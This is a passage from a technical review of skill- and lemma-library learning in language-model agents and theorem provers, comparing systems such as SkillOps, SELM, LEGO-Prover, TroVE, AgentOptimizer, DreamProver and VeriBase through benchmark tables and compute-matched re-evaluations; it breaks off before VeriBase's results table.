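U is the share of recent calls that used the skill successfully. R measures how many duplicates the skill has, C measures how well it fits the skills it connects to, and F measures how often it fails. G is 1 if the skill has no check for its result and 0 if it has one. The weight w is the same for all five.

When the health score has changed enough, SkillOps merges duplicates, removes rarely useful copies, repairs failing skills and adds missing checks. It can also add an adapter, a small piece of code that converts one skill's output into the form the next skill needs. Most of this follows fixed rules. For example, SkillOps can restore a missing file from a duplicate skill.

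Song and colleagues tested seven agents with a library of 200 skills before and after maintenance. The tasks were 185 household chores from ALFWorld, a text-based simulation, and each agent had to plan exactly the same actions as a reference solution. The results are averages over three versions of the library:

| How the agent selects skills | Original library (%) | Maintained library (%) |
|---|---:|---:|
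| Keywords and similarity | 38.2 | 41.1 |
| SkillWeaver-style testing and repair | 41.3 | 43.8 |
| Similarity alone | 32.3 | 33.4 |
| Keywords alone | 41.8 | 42.8 |
| Graph of dependencies | 42.8 | 43.6 |
| Ranking by a language model | 49.8 | 50.3 |
| No selection, whole library in the prompt | 11.9 | 11.9 |

The maintained library's gains over the unmaintained one range from 0 to 2.9 percentage points, or at most 16 of 555 attempts. The budgets were nearly matched, since each agent's token use differed by no more than 0.3% between the two libraries. Even with 2,000 skills, one maintenance pass took nine model calls and cost less than a cent. But the test doesn't show whether either library was better than none, because it compared them only with each other.

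SkillOps also has its own planner, which selects and connects skills. With both the planner and maintenance, SkillOps solved 79.5% of the tasks, compared with 70.6% for the best alternative, the agent that ranks skills with a language model. It also used fewer tokens, about 110 per task compared with 867. Most of the result came from the planner, since success fell to 15.7% without it and to 71.9% without maintenance.

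SkillOps's lead over the alternative is uncertain. In a follow-up that gave both agents the same structured information about each task, each solved 79.5% of the tasks. Without that information, SkillOps solved 77.3% and the alternative 70.8%, but elsewhere the paper reports only 51.0% for the alternative under what appear to be the same conditions.

The library also matched the tasks poorly, since its skills came from SkillsBench, which covers subjects such as finance and cybersecurity, and the tasks were household chores. To make larger libraries, Song and colleagues added damaged copies of these skills, including some that were unchanged except for a new name. SkillOps detects duplicates by looking for identical contents, so it could easily find these. Duplicates that an agent writes on separate occasions will usually differ in their details, a problem that babble's equations address.

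### SELM: keeping skills that have worked

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SELM*, manage skills written as text instead of code. SELM gives each skill a utility score u, based on the results of tasks for which the agent retrieved it. It updates the score after each batch of tasks:

u ← 0.6 · u + 0.4 · r

Here r is the average result of those tasks in the latest batch, from 0 to 1. A skill with a utility of 0.5 drops to 0.3 after a batch in which every task fails. After five such batches, its utility is 0.04, below the 0.05 threshold at which SELM removes a skill.

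Utility also affects retrieval. SELM considers only general skills and those in the same category as the task, and gives the agent the three with the highest scores:

retrieval score = 0.4 · relevance + 0.6 · utility

A skill with relevance 0.9 and utility 0.2 scores 0.48, while one with relevance 0.6 and utility 0.7 scores 0.66. SELM therefore ranks the second skill higher, even though its description is a weaker match.

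After each batch, a language model analyses the trajectories in each category separately. It then proposes changes to the library, such as adding, editing or deleting skills and voting existing ones up or down. SELM tests the changed library on a separate set of tasks and keeps it only if the score improves. It retires skills with low utility or too many downvotes to a "graveyard" and blocks their names from reuse. The active library holds up to 30 skills.

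Hu and colleagues compared SELM with other ways of writing and improving skills, using three language models and four benchmarks. SELM had the best score in 22 of 24 comparisons, leading by 0.7 to 4.4 percentage points. With Claude Opus 4.6, it solved 56.8% of spreadsheet tasks, compared with 54.3% for the next best method and 44.3% without skills.

They then removed parts of SELM on the same spreadsheet tasks, where the full system scored 56.5% in this experiment:

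| Version | Tasks solved (%) |
|---|---:|
| Full SELM | 56.5 |
| Without the graveyard | 50.4 |
| Without utility in retrieval | 49.2 |
| Without utility scores | 46.3 |
| Without testing changes to the library | 42.5 |

Without the test, the agent did slightly worse than with no skills. As with ASI and ReGAL, checking what goes into the library made a large difference. Adding skills alone was not enough. In a run with the smaller model Qwen3-30B-A3B, the library grew from five to ten skills in the first round, but success on the selection tasks stayed at 17.5%.

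The utility score is a rough guide to whether a skill helps, because all three retrieved skills receive credit for a success even if the agent needed only one or none. A skill that SELM retrieves mostly for easy tasks will also look useful. Zhang describes an experiment by Cho and Park in which agents did better on tasks where they retrieved skills than on tasks where they didn't. But when the skills were switched off, the agents did better still on the tasks where they had retrieved them. SELM's test of the whole library is more reliable, because it compares the old and new versions on the same tasks.

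SELM prevents two skills from having the same name, but it doesn't detect duplicates with different names. Hu and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest comparing the skills' meanings.

Hu and colleagues used the same underlying model and scoring for every method in a comparison, but did not equalise the computation spent on building and testing the skills. SELM runs the agent on training tasks, analyses the trajectories and tests each proposed library, while the agent without skills does none of this.

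## LEGO-Prover, TroVE and AgentOptimizer: higher scores with little reuse

ASI solved more web tasks with its library than without one, but a plain agent with a few extra steps did about as well, so the library may not explain the gain. The same doubt applies to three systems from 2024 that build libraries for mathematics. LEGO-Prover collects lemmas, TroVE collects Python functions, and AgentOptimizer collects tools that an agent can call. Their papers each reported a gain of roughly 9 to 11 percentage points over a baseline on at least one benchmark. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues reran all three systems to find out whether solutions to different problems used the same library entries, and whether the gains remained when the baseline had the same budget.

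### LEGO-Prover: two groups of processes and one store of lemmas

A formal proof is written as code so that a program can check every step. In *LEGO-Prover*, Wang, Xin and colleagues (2024) had a language model write such proofs for the proof checker Isabelle. The problems came from miniF2F, a set of 488 that range from basic algebra to the International Mathematical Olympiad. In the main experiments, each problem came with a proof in ordinary English, which the system had to turn into code.

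Two groups of processes run at the same time and share a store of lemmas. The "provers" work on the problems:

1. The model rewrites the English proof in short steps and lists lemmas that might help.
2. The prover retrieves similar lemmas from the store.
3. The model writes a complete Isabelle proof, in which it can copy the retrieved lemmas or add new ones.
4. Isabelle checks the result. Lemmas that pass go into the store, and the statements of those that fail go onto a list of requests.

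The "evolvers" try to prove the requested lemmas and rewrite lemmas in the library to make them more general, for example by replacing a specific number with a variable. Isabelle checks the new lemmas too, and the system discards near-copies of existing ones. The library grew to 22,532 lemmas, about half of them rewritten versions of others.

With GPT-3.5 and 100 attempts per problem, LEGO-Prover proved 50.0% of the test problems. The best earlier system had proved 45.5%. Draft-Sketch-Prove, which translates the English proof without a library, had proved 39.3% with an older model.

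Wang, Xin and colleagues also tested their system without its library, on the other half of miniF2F. The success rate fell from 55.3% to 50.4%, a difference of 12 problems out of 244. The gap grew from 3.3 points after 50 attempts to 4.9 after 100, as one would expect if the library became more useful as it grew. But removing the library also removed the evolvers and their computation. The evolvers' work includes retrying lemmas that a prover needed but failed to prove, which can help with that problem even if no other problem needs the lemma.

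### TroVE: three ways to answer each question

Wang, Neubig and Fried (2024), in *TroVE*, had a language model answer questions by writing Python programs. TroVE takes the questions one at a time and never sees the correct answers. For each question, the model writes 15 programs, five with each of three prompts:

- **Skip:** solve the question with ordinary Python.
- **Create:** write a new helper function and use it in the solution.
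- **Import:** use functions from the library.

TroVE runs the programs and takes the most common answer. If several programs give that answer, it picks the one with the fewest operations, and if that program contains a new function, the function joins the library. Every 200 questions, TroVE removes functions with fewer than λ uses:

λ = ½ · log₁₀(n)

Here n is the number of questions so far. After 1,000 questions, λ is 1.5, so a function used only once is removed. Most of the finished libraries had about ten functions or fewer.

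The main tests used CodeLlama-7B, a small model for writing code. On algebra questions from MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, TroVE's accuracy was 25%, compared with 15% for a baseline that used only the Skip prompt. Wang, Neubig and Fried ran each experiment five times and reported the best run.

TroVE also reports a benefit for people who have to check the programs. Six participants judged whether solutions to questions about tables were correct. With TroVE's programs, they took an average of 17.5 seconds and were right 87% of the time, compared with 25.5 seconds and 77% with the baseline's. Programs with helper functions written for a single question led to similar accuracy but took 30.7 seconds to check. The later audits examined the methods' accuracy and computation, so they don't contradict this result.

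### AgentOptimizer: revising tools before the test

*Offline Training of Language Model Agents with Functions as Learnable Weights* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced AgentOptimizer, which builds its library in advance on problems with known answers. In the mathematics experiments, an agent first attempts 20 training problems. GPT-4 reads the full record of these attempts, then adds, revises or removes functions one at a time. The agent tries the same problems again with the updated set of functions. If its score drops, AgentOptimizer restores the previous set and shows GPT-4 the failed set. It stops after several updates in a row bring no improvement.

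Zhang and colleagues then tested each agent on 80 new problems from the same branch of mathematics. One agent, ReAct, alternates between reasoning and actions, and could already run Python code. With the learned tools, it solved 50 of the 80 precalculus problems (62.5%), up from 43 (53.8%). Across two agents and seven branches, the tools raised the test score in 11 of 14 comparisons.

Revising the functions gradually was important. When GPT-4 instead rewrote the whole set in each round, the agent did worse than with no learned tools in two of the three subjects tested. On counting and probability, for example, it scored 70.0% with the rewritten tools, 72.5% with no learned tools and 76.3% with the full method.

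### Lemmas that served a single proof

In their 2024 workshop paper, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues examined the records that LEGO-Prover's developers released. Only 1,233 of the system's more than 20,000 lemmas appeared in the prompts that led to successful proofs. One of them appeared word for word in two proofs. Since a model might change a comment or a space when it copies a lemma, the researchers also searched for the lemmas' names. Six names appeared in two proofs, and none in three.

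They later repeated the count with five other models, running LEGO-Prover three times with each:

| Model | Proofs found | Lemmas in their prompts | Copied in at least one proof | Named in at least one proof | Copied in two or more | Named in two or more |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| o3-mini | 20 | 75 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 22 | 83 | 5 | 54 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 43 | 121 | 2 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
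| Llama 3.1 8B | 212 | 721 | 56 | 231 | 1 | 3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 189 | 583 | 13 | 47 | 0 | 1 |

The models did use lemmas from the store, and Llama 3.1 did so often. But nearly every lemma served only one problem.

This is compatible with what Wang, Xin and colleagues found when they read their own system's proofs. Retrieved lemmas had helped with 24% of 135 solved problems, and about half of those proofs used the lemma directly. These figures include lemmas that helped only once. Of the directly used lemmas, 71% came from the list of requests that provers generate for lemmas that would help with the current problem.

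Their example of direct use shows how specific such a lemma can be. The problem was to prove, for every positive x, that

2 − √2 ≥ 2 − x − 1/(2x)

and the retrieved lemma stated that

x + 1/(2x) ≥ √2

Subtracting 2 from both sides of the problem and changing the signs gives the lemma. The lemma therefore contains almost the whole solution, and few other problems seem likely to need it.

The only lemma whose name recurred in three or more proofs defined f(x) as 5x + 4 and then proved that 5x + 4 equals f(x). The one lemma that Llama 3.1 copied into two proofs was a better candidate for a library because it stated the general rule aᵐⁿ = (aᵐ)ⁿ.

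### Lemmas as worked examples

Wang, Xin and colleagues had argued that many lemmas help as examples even when the model can't copy them. In one case, a lemma about the product of 4, 8, 12 and so on helped the model write a different lemma about a product of fractions. If this happened across many problems, the library would be valuable even though the model rarely reuses lemmas directly.

To test this, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues used the soft-use score, the share of a lemma's tokens that reappear in the proof in the same order. For this score, they split the text at spaces. Suppose a lemma contains this line:

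```text
have a + b = c by simp
```

and the finished proof contains this one:

```text
have a + d = c using h by simp
```

Seven of the lemma's eight tokens reappear in order, so the score is 7/8, or about 0.88. The new `d` accounts for the one token that doesn't match, and the added `using h` doesn't lower the score.

A high score does not always mean that a proof reused a lemma, because Isabelle proofs share a lot of standard wording. One problem was to find the product (2 + 3)(2² + 3²)(2⁴ + 3⁴) and so on up to 2⁶⁴ + 3⁶⁴, which equals 3¹²⁸ − 2¹²⁸. GPT-4o mini received a lemma that gave the general formula for n such factors and copied it almost exactly, for a score of 0.96. It also received two versions of a lemma that k¹² = (k⁶)², which scored about 0.70 even though the proof used none of their methods. A largely irrelevant lemma about a different function scored 0.38.

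Berlot-Attwell and colleagues therefore counted the solved problems that showed soft use and soft reuse at every threshold from 0 to 1. By a threshold of 0.7, soft reuse was within one standard deviation of zero. At the threshold where it reached zero, 30 to 40% of the problems still showed soft use, so the models were adapting lemmas, but each for only one problem.

The researchers got the same result when they compared retrieved lemmas with lemmas that the model had written but the prover had not retrieved. The retrieved lemmas were more likely to resemble one proof closely, but no more likely to resemble two. They also used embeddings to compare lemmas and proofs by meaning. A reusable lemma should be close to at least two proofs, but similarity dropped sharply between the closest proof and the second closest.

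These results suggest that the lemmas themselves were too specific to use on a second problem. Two later systems, DreamProver and VeriBase, try to avoid this by building general lemmas in a separate step.

### TroVE and AgentOptimizer did reuse functions

The 2024 paper found little more reuse in TroVE. On the MATH benchmark, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues counted 15 learned functions, all in three of the seven subjects. Across 3,201 questions, correct solutions reused only two of these functions, three times in total. The count excludes import statements such as `import math`, which TroVE also stores, because a model can easily write these without a library.

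Their 2026 count covered every correct program written with the Import prompt over three runs, including those that lost the vote. It showed more reuse, especially in TabMWP, a set of word problems about tables, where one run's `total_cost` function was reused 2,716 times. On MATH, however, CodeLlama still reused no learned function in algebra, geometry, intermediate algebra or precalculus.

Most of TroVE's functions were also trivial. The researchers picked three at random. One divided n by k, and another checked whether a number was a multiple of 12. The third was meant to recognise cubes:

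```python
def is_cube(x):
    return x ** 3 == x
```

This checks whether a number equals its cube, which is true only of −1, 0 and 1, so it would fail to identify 8 as a cube. One of the functions that CodeLlama reused most in number theory computes the greatest common divisor, which Python already provides a function for.

AgentOptimizer came closest to working as intended. It learned functions in every run, and the agent called them on new problems. In one run with GPT-4o on precalculus, for example, the learned function `execute_math_code` appeared in 21 of 48 correct solutions. Some functions were specific, such as one that calculated a cone's volume and surface area. But most of the functions the agent used were very general, and typically passed an expression to SymPy, a standard Python package for algebra. The baseline agent could do that too, since it could run any Python code.

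### Higher scores from more computation

LEGO-Prover's developers compared it with other systems by the number of attempts at each problem. An attempt takes much more computation in LEGO-Prover than in Draft-Sketch-Prove, because the provers work in two stages while the evolvers run alongside them. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues used three provers and eight evolvers. In *LLM Library Learning Fails*, Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2025) report that each attempt took 5.8 times as much computation with GPT-4o mini, 5.9 times with GPT-4o and 14.2 times with o3-mini. They suggest that o3-mini, which reasons at length before answering, may need more reasoning to create or use lemmas than to prove the theorem directly. The 2026 paper gives a range of 6 to 14 times, though its token totals for Qwen3-14B imply a ratio of nearly 16.

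The next table compares the two systems, first with the same number of attempts and then with LEGO-Prover limited to about the baseline's budget. Each figure is the percentage of miniF2F test problems solved, averaged over three runs. To save money, the researchers tested three of the models on only part of the test set.

| Model | Share of test set | Draft-Sketch-Prove | LEGO-Prover, same attempts | LEGO-Prover, same budget |
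|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | 20% | 23.1 | 29.3 | 23.8 |
| o3-mini | 10% | 19.4 | 27.8 | 15.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | 10% | 20.8 | 30.6 | 15.3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 100% | 35.9 | 25.8 | 17.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 8.2 | 29.0 | 15.7 |

With the same number of attempts, LEGO-Prover led with four of the five models. At a matched budget, its lead disappeared with GPT-4o and reversed with o3-mini and Qwen3-14B. The reversals are weak evidence on their own, because they come from a tenth of the test set, which is only 24 problems. With o3-mini, the difference between 19.4% and 15.3% is three proofs over three runs, 14 compared with 11.

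This comparison may have stopped before LEGO-Prover's library had time to grow. With o3-mini, the matched budget allowed LEGO-Prover only four attempts per problem instead of 50. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues therefore also gave Draft-Sketch-Prove more attempts, until it had used about as much computation as the full LEGO-Prover run. Draft-Sketch-Prove generally did as well as LEGO-Prover or better throughout, except with Llama 3.1. With o3-mini, the researchers ran out of money before reaching the full budget.

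The results with GPT-4o mini may understate what LEGO-Prover can do. It solved 25.8% of the test problems, about half the share its developers reported with the older GPT-3.5, while Draft-Sketch-Prove came close to its earlier score. The researchers tried five other prompt wordings on a small sample and found no improvement, so the gap remains unexplained. The gap doesn't affect the finding on reuse, because the original records show the same pattern.

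### The exception with Llama 3.1

Llama 3.1 solved 29.0% of the problems with LEGO-Prover and 8.2% with Draft-Sketch-Prove. Giving Draft-Sketch-Prove extra computation closed more than half of this gap, but LEGO-Prover stayed ahead. LEGO-Prover also led when both systems had the smaller computation budget.

To test whether reuse explained the remaining advantage, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues blocked sharing between problems. Lemmas written for a problem could help only with later attempts at that same problem. This test kept the library, the evolvers and about the same amount of computation, whereas LEGO-Prover's developers had removed the library and the evolvers together.

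The system solved 30.9% of the problems without sharing and 29.0% with it. The standard deviations were 1.3 and 2.1 points, so the results are about equal. This comparison is stronger evidence than the reuse counts because it covers every way work on one problem could help with another. For example, an evolver might use one problem's lemma as a model for another's, which would leave little trace in the finished proof.

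LEGO-Prover's advantage with Llama 3.1 must therefore come from work on individual problems. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues suggest that this model may be better at correcting code than at writing it correctly the first time. In their earlier paper, they ran the system with GPT-4o mini on 12 problems, and it solved one fewer when they blocked sharing between problems. That test was too small to show whether sharing helps. They did not repeat the full version with the other models.

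### TroVE with equal numbers of attempts

*A Compute-Matched Re-Evaluation of TroVE on MATH* (Sesterhenn, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues, 2025) gave the plain baseline 15 attempts per question, the same number as TroVE. With CodeLlama, the baseline's accuracy over the seven MATH subjects was 24%, twice the 12% reported in the original comparison. TroVE scored 20% in the original comparison and 22% in the rerun.

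They then found a mistake that had lowered TroVE's accuracy. Its developers had described one vote among all 15 answers, but their code held a separate vote for each prompt and then chose among the three winners. Suppose the correct answer, 12, gets two of the five votes with each prompt, and the other three votes go to 7 with the first prompt, 8 with the second and 9 with the third. The winners are then 7, 8 and 9, even though 12 has six votes in total and each of them has only three. With a single vote, TroVE's accuracy rose to 25%, one point above the baseline, but the difference was not statistically significant.

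The library contributed little to that score. Sesterhenn and colleagues gave each prompt five attempts at each question and counted the question as solved if any attempt was right. For 8% of the questions, only the Create prompt succeeded. For 6%, only Skip did, and for 4%, only Import, the prompt that uses the library. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues had earlier replaced the five Import attempts with more Create and Skip attempts. Accuracy rose in three of the four subjects they tested, including from 25.8% to 29.0% in number theory.

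Choosing the right answer was a much larger problem. If TroVE had always picked a correct answer when there was one among its 15 candidates, it would have solved 44% of the questions. With the same perfect selection, the baseline would have solved 43%. Sesterhenn and colleagues conclude that better selection could help more than more varied prompts.

The 2026 paper breaks the matched results down by subject and adds a newer model. Both systems made 15 attempts per question, with TroVE's vote corrected. In a check on some of the TabMWP questions, the baseline used 13% fewer tokens, so the match slightly favoured TroVE. The table gives average accuracy in per cent:

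| Questions | CodeLlama, plain | CodeLlama, TroVE | Llama 3.1, plain | Llama 3.1, TroVE |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Algebra | 26.7 | 29.1 | 40.1 | 36.3 |
| Counting | 23.6 | 26.9 | 30.9 | 28.9 |
| Geometry | 8.4 | 7.7 | 16.3 | 14.1 |
| Intermediate algebra | 13.6 | 12.9 | 22.5 | 19.8 |
| Number theory | 28.0 | 29.6 | 40.1 | 38.2 |
| Prealgebra | 32.8 | 32.3 | 49.0 | 40.8 |
| Precalculus | 15.4 | 20.4 | 19.2 | 20.1 |
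| TabMWP (tables) | 45.4 | 40.1 | 64.1 | 57.2 |
| WTQ (tables) | 18.7 | 14.7 | 19.4 | 14.3 |
| HiTab (tables) | 17.1 | 16.2 | 23.5 | 22.3 |

With CodeLlama, TroVE kept an advantage in four of the seven MATH subjects, and its five-point lead in precalculus is well outside the usual variation between runs. But CodeLlama reused no learned functions in precalculus or algebra, so reuse can't explain the precalculus lead. Stored import statements may have helped by reminding the model of useful packages, or the three different prompts may have helped by producing more varied answers. Sesterhenn and colleagues found that TroVE gave 5.5 different answers per question on average, compared with 4.8 for the baseline, and the difference was largest in precalculus.

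With Llama 3.1, TroVE was ahead only in precalculus, by less than a point. On TabMWP, where it reused functions thousands of times, it did worse than plain sampling with both models. Frequent reuse therefore doesn't guarantee that a library helps. A model that can write `sum` gains little from calling a library function that only adds up a column, and it may choose the wrong function.

### AgentOptimizer with and without its tools

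AgentOptimizer lost its advantage even without a matched budget. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues compared it with the same agent without learned tools in seven tests, two with GPT-4o and five with GPT-4o mini. AgentOptimizer tied in two and did slightly worse in five. With GPT-4o, it solved 61.7% of precalculus problems and 64.2% of geometry problems, compared with 63.3% and 66.3% without the tools.

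Building and using the precalculus library cost $10.94 per run, compared with $1.87 for the plain agent. Most of that went to training, but the 80 test problems alone also cost more with the tools, at $2.20. Since the tools neither saved money nor raised accuracy, using them on more problems would never have recovered the cost of training.

The rerun could not repeat the original experiment exactly because OpenAI had withdrawn the original GPT-4 model and the original random selection of problems was not public, so the researchers had to draw a new one. With 80 problems per test, both the original seven-problem gain in precalculus and the small losses in the rerun could easily be chance.

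### DynaSaur: a strong agent with low reuse

Low reuse also occurs outside mathematics. *DynaSaur* (Nguyen, Lai and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent that acts by writing Python functions and stores them for later tasks. When the paper was published, the agent led the public ranking on GAIA, a benchmark of practical questions for AI assistants. Yet the paper reports that the agent rarely reused its functions directly, and suggests that a better order of training tasks might help.

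Berlot-Attwell and colleagues think that extra computation could explain both findings. The comparison gave every agent 20 steps, but a step may use more computation in one system than in another. They did not rerun DynaSaur, so this remains a hypothesis. Another explanation is that writing new functions helps an agent when its built-in actions fail, as Nguyen, Lai and colleagues report. This benefit wouldn't require a library.

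### Could these tasks have rewarded a library?

Berlot-Attwell and colleagues emphasise that their results do not rule out that library learning with language models can work. They tested three systems, all of which learned through prompts, without further training of the model. In 2024, they called the original claims sensible, because the developers had designed their systems for library learning and compared them with reasonable baselines. They thank TroVE's first author, Zhiruo Wang, among others, for conversations about the work.

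Another limit is that all the models used are well behind those of late 2026. A stronger model might write more general lemmas and recognise when to use them, but it might also have less need for a library. These experiments can't show which effect would be larger.

The benchmarks may also have contained little to reuse. After reading through MATH, the researchers tentatively concluded that its questions are too varied, and that standard Python packages already cover what they have in common. DreamCoder's tasks were closely related, and the language it started with lacked the functions that DreamCoder needed to learn. If a system finds no useful functions in MATH, it may have missed them or there may have been none.

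Berlot-Attwell and colleagues propose separating these explanations with an artificial test set based on a known library. The designers might, for example, write 20 functions and then create tasks whose shortest solutions combine them. They could then check how many of the 20 a system discovers, whether it calls them in later tasks, and how much a perfect library would have helped. The nuts-and-bolts drawings used to test Stitch and babble may be an accidental example of such a test set, if their creators did generate them from hand-designed functions.

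The researchers also suspect that language models are better at using general tools than at writing them. This fits the SkillsBench results, where agents benefited from curated skills but not from skills they wrote themselves. The researchers suggest letting a conventional algorithm such as Stitch extract the shared code, as LILO does, or training models to write reusable functions. The training reward could depend on how much a function compresses existing solutions.

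## DreamProver and VeriBase: building lemma libraries in a separate step

A proof checker verifies each entry in a library of machine-checked lemmas, so every lemma is true, unlike functions in a library of ordinary code, which can be wrong, as TroVE's `is_cube` was. But nearly all of LEGO-Prover's lemmas, though true, were used in only one proof. The open questions are whether a lemma is general enough to help with other theorems, and whether the prover will find it when needed.

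These two requirements can conflict. LEGO-Prover's lemma that x + 1/(2x) ≥ √2 for positive x fits one problem exactly. The more general lemma that p + q ≥ 2√(pq) for positive p and q gives the same result when p = x and q = 1/(2x). It could help in far more proofs, but the prover has to notice the substitution. The same difficulty arises in Mathlib, the proof checker Lean's main mathematics library, which has over 100,000 entries. According to *LeanSearch v2* (2026), finding the right lemma is hard mainly because seeing the connection takes mathematical reasoning, though the library's size adds to the problem.

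DreamProver and VeriBase, which both use Lean, separate proving from library building. They first collect proofs, then generalise, merge and discard library entries, and finally test the finished library on new problems.

### How DreamProver builds its library

*DreamProver* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) adapts DreamCoder's wake-sleep cycle to proving theorems. It starts with an empty library and up to 100 training theorems from one field, such as inequalities, and runs the cycle five times.

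In DreamProver's wake phase, a language model tries to prove each theorem with the current lemmas. If it fails, it writes a proof sketch with gaps, and DreamProver turns each gap into a smaller theorem, which it can split again. DreamProver collects the theorems that the model proves directly and uses them as material for new lemmas.

The sleep phase consolidates them:

1. The model describes each collected theorem in words, and DreamProver groups theorems with similar descriptions.
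2. For each group, the model proposes general lemmas that could help prove its members. DreamProver keeps a proposal only if its logical structure resembles that of at least one theorem in the group.
3. DreamProver discards proposals that nearly duplicate existing lemmas.
4. The model tries to prove the remaining proposals, and Lean checks the proofs.

When the library is full, DreamProver removes the lemmas that earlier proofs used least. Each library has fewer than 100 lemmas, so all of them fit in the prompt and the model only has to recognise which ones apply, without searching for them first.

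### A DreamProver lemma in a new proof

Many of the lemmas are textbook results. One is Titu's lemma, which holds for all positive a, b and c:

(x + y + z)² / (a + b + c) ≤ x²/a + y²/b + z²/c

One of the test problems was to prove, again for positive a, b and c, that

a/√(a² + 8bc) + b/√(b² + 8ac) + c/√(c² + 8ab) ≥ 1

Call the three square roots d₁, d₂ and d₃, and let T = a + b + c and S = a·d₁ + b·d₂ + c·d₃. DreamProver's proof uses the lemma twice:

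1. With a, b and c as the numerators (before squaring) and a·d₁, b·d₂ and c·d₃ as the denominators, the lemma shows that the left-hand side of the problem is at least T²/S.
2. With a·d₁, b·d₂ and c·d₃ as the numerators and a, b and c as the denominators, it shows that S²/T is at most a³ + b³ + c³ + 24abc. That sum is at most T³, so S² ≤ T⁴ and therefore S ≤ T².

It follows that T²/S is at least 1, which proves the result.

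### DreamProver's results

Zhang, Sun and colleagues compared DreamProver with Hilbert, a system that also splits theorems into smaller ones but keeps no lemmas between problems. These are the numbers of test theorems proved with GPT-5.3-Codex, which had 32 attempts per theorem when used alone:

| Field | Test theorems | Model alone | Hilbert | DreamProver |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Inequalities | 154 | 56 | 89 | 104 |
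| Number theory | 106 | 15 | 16 | 37 |
| Combinatorics | 43 | 12 | 17 | 26 |

DreamProver also beat Hilbert in all three fields with Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro. With GPT-5.3-Codex, DreamProver's proofs averaged about half the length of Hilbert's, although the two averages cover different sets of solved problems.

Hilbert differs from DreamProver in more than the library, so the better test is to change only the library. Zhang, Sun and colleagues did this on the inequalities:

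| Version of DreamProver | Theorems proved |
|---|---:|
| Full system | 104 |
| Library built in a single pass | 76 |
| Single pass, without grouping similar theorems | 53 |
| No library | 55 |
| Single pass with retrieval, similar to LEGO-Prover | 61 |

When the system skipped repeated refinement or grouping, its library was large and full of specific lemmas, and it did no better than with no library. Nearly all of the benefit therefore depended on consolidating the lemmas. Because the lemmas are familiar, the library could also be compared with a hand-picked list of textbook inequalities, but the paper doesn't include this comparison.

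DreamProver also did well in plane geometry and machine learning theory, two fields that Mathlib covers poorly. With GPT-5.3-Codex, it proved 95 of 122 theorems from machine learning theory, compared with 59 for the model alone. But it used more than twice as many output tokens, and the paper didn't test DreamProver without its library, so the gain could come from the extra computation or from splitting up the problems.

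### Reuse and budget in DreamProver

Zhang, Sun and colleagues counted how often the test proofs used the library:

| Field | Lemmas in library | Lemmas used | Total uses | Proofs that used a lemma |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Inequalities | 41 | 35 | 93 | 71 of 104 |
| Number theory | 75 | 29 | 37 | 29 of 37 |
| Combinatorics | 39 | 19 | 23 | 18 of 26 |

DreamProver does not report how many lemmas served at least two test theorems, but its totals limit the possible number. For inequalities, 35 lemmas covered 71 theorems, an average of at least two each, so some lemmas were clearly reused directly. In number theory, at most eight of the 29 lemmas could have served more than one test theorem, and in combinatorics at most four of 19. Even a single use means more here than in LEGO-Prover, because DreamProver learned the lemma from other problems.

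The budgets were only partly matched. DreamProver used an average of 48% fewer output tokens than Hilbert by the paper's calculation, which leaves out training. The per-problem figures imply these totals when training on 100 problems is included:

| Field | DreamProver, with training (million tokens) | Hilbert (million tokens) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Inequalities | 108 | 112 |
| Number theory | 115 | 122 |
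| Combinatorics | 36 | 25 |

So DreamProver's lead over Hilbert doesn't come from a larger token budget, except perhaps in combinatorics.

The paper doesn't give token figures for the version without a library, so we can't tell how well it would do with the same total number of tokens. For inequalities, training added about 37% to the tokens DreamProver used on the test. That much extra computation seems unlikely to raise the number of proofs from 55 to 104, but the experiment doesn't rule this out.

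### How VeriBase keeps code and lemmas together

*VeriBase* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) builds libraries for software verification, which means proving that a program meets its specification on every possible input. These proofs can be far longer than the code. The operating-system kernel seL4, for example, required over 200,000 lines of proof for about 7,500 lines of C.

Most of VeriBase's tasks require an agent to write a program and prove it correct. A lemma about one sorting function is little help if the agent writes a different function, so VeriBase stores functions together with the lemmas about them. It works in three phases.

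An agent first solves a large set of tasks, then generalises each solution, starting with the code. For example, one program sorted integers by their last digit, using a step that inserted a number into a sorted list. The agent turned this step into a separate function and replaced "last digit" with a parameter, so the function could insert any kind of item by any sorting rule. It then generalised the lemma that insertion neither loses nor duplicates items, and Lean checked the new code and proofs.

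The third phase, harvesting, combines the results. VeriBase first keeps only the functions and lemmas that have close matches in at least two other tasks. The agent then compares each remaining candidate with the library and adds it, skips it or merges it with an existing entry. For example, one task produced a function that listed the numbers from 0 to n, but the library already had a function that listed the numbers between any two limits. The agent skipped the new function and adapted its lemmas to the existing one.

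The general library came from 4,191 programming tasks, of which the agent solved 3,835. Harvesting reduced about 12,400 candidates to 1,609 functions and 3,239 theorems. Zhang, Li and colleagues also built a smaller library for each benchmark from tasks outside its test set.

### A VeriBase lemma in a new program

One of the original tasks was to find how many chairs a waiting room needs. Its solution contributed to a function, here called `list_max`, that returns the largest number in a list. The library also has two lemmas about applying `list_max` to the values f(0), f(1), …, f(n − 1):

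- For every j below n, f(j) is at most the result.
- If n is at least 1, some i below n has f(i) equal to the result.

A test task asked for the greatest coverage that remains after removing one interval from a list. In Python, the agent's solution would look like this:

```python
def best_coverage(intervals):
    n = len(intervals)
    return list_max([coverage_after_removal(intervals, i) for i in range(n)])
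```

The first lemma proves that no choice of interval gives higher coverage than the answer, and the second proves that some choice gives exactly that coverage. The agent still had to write and reason about `coverage_after_removal`. Using GLM 5.2, it finished in 213 seconds with the library, but ran out of time after 1,800 seconds without one.

### VeriBase's results

Zhang, Li and colleagues tested the libraries with DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.7 Max. The baseline was the same agent without a library. This table shows the percentage of tasks solved, averaged over the three models:

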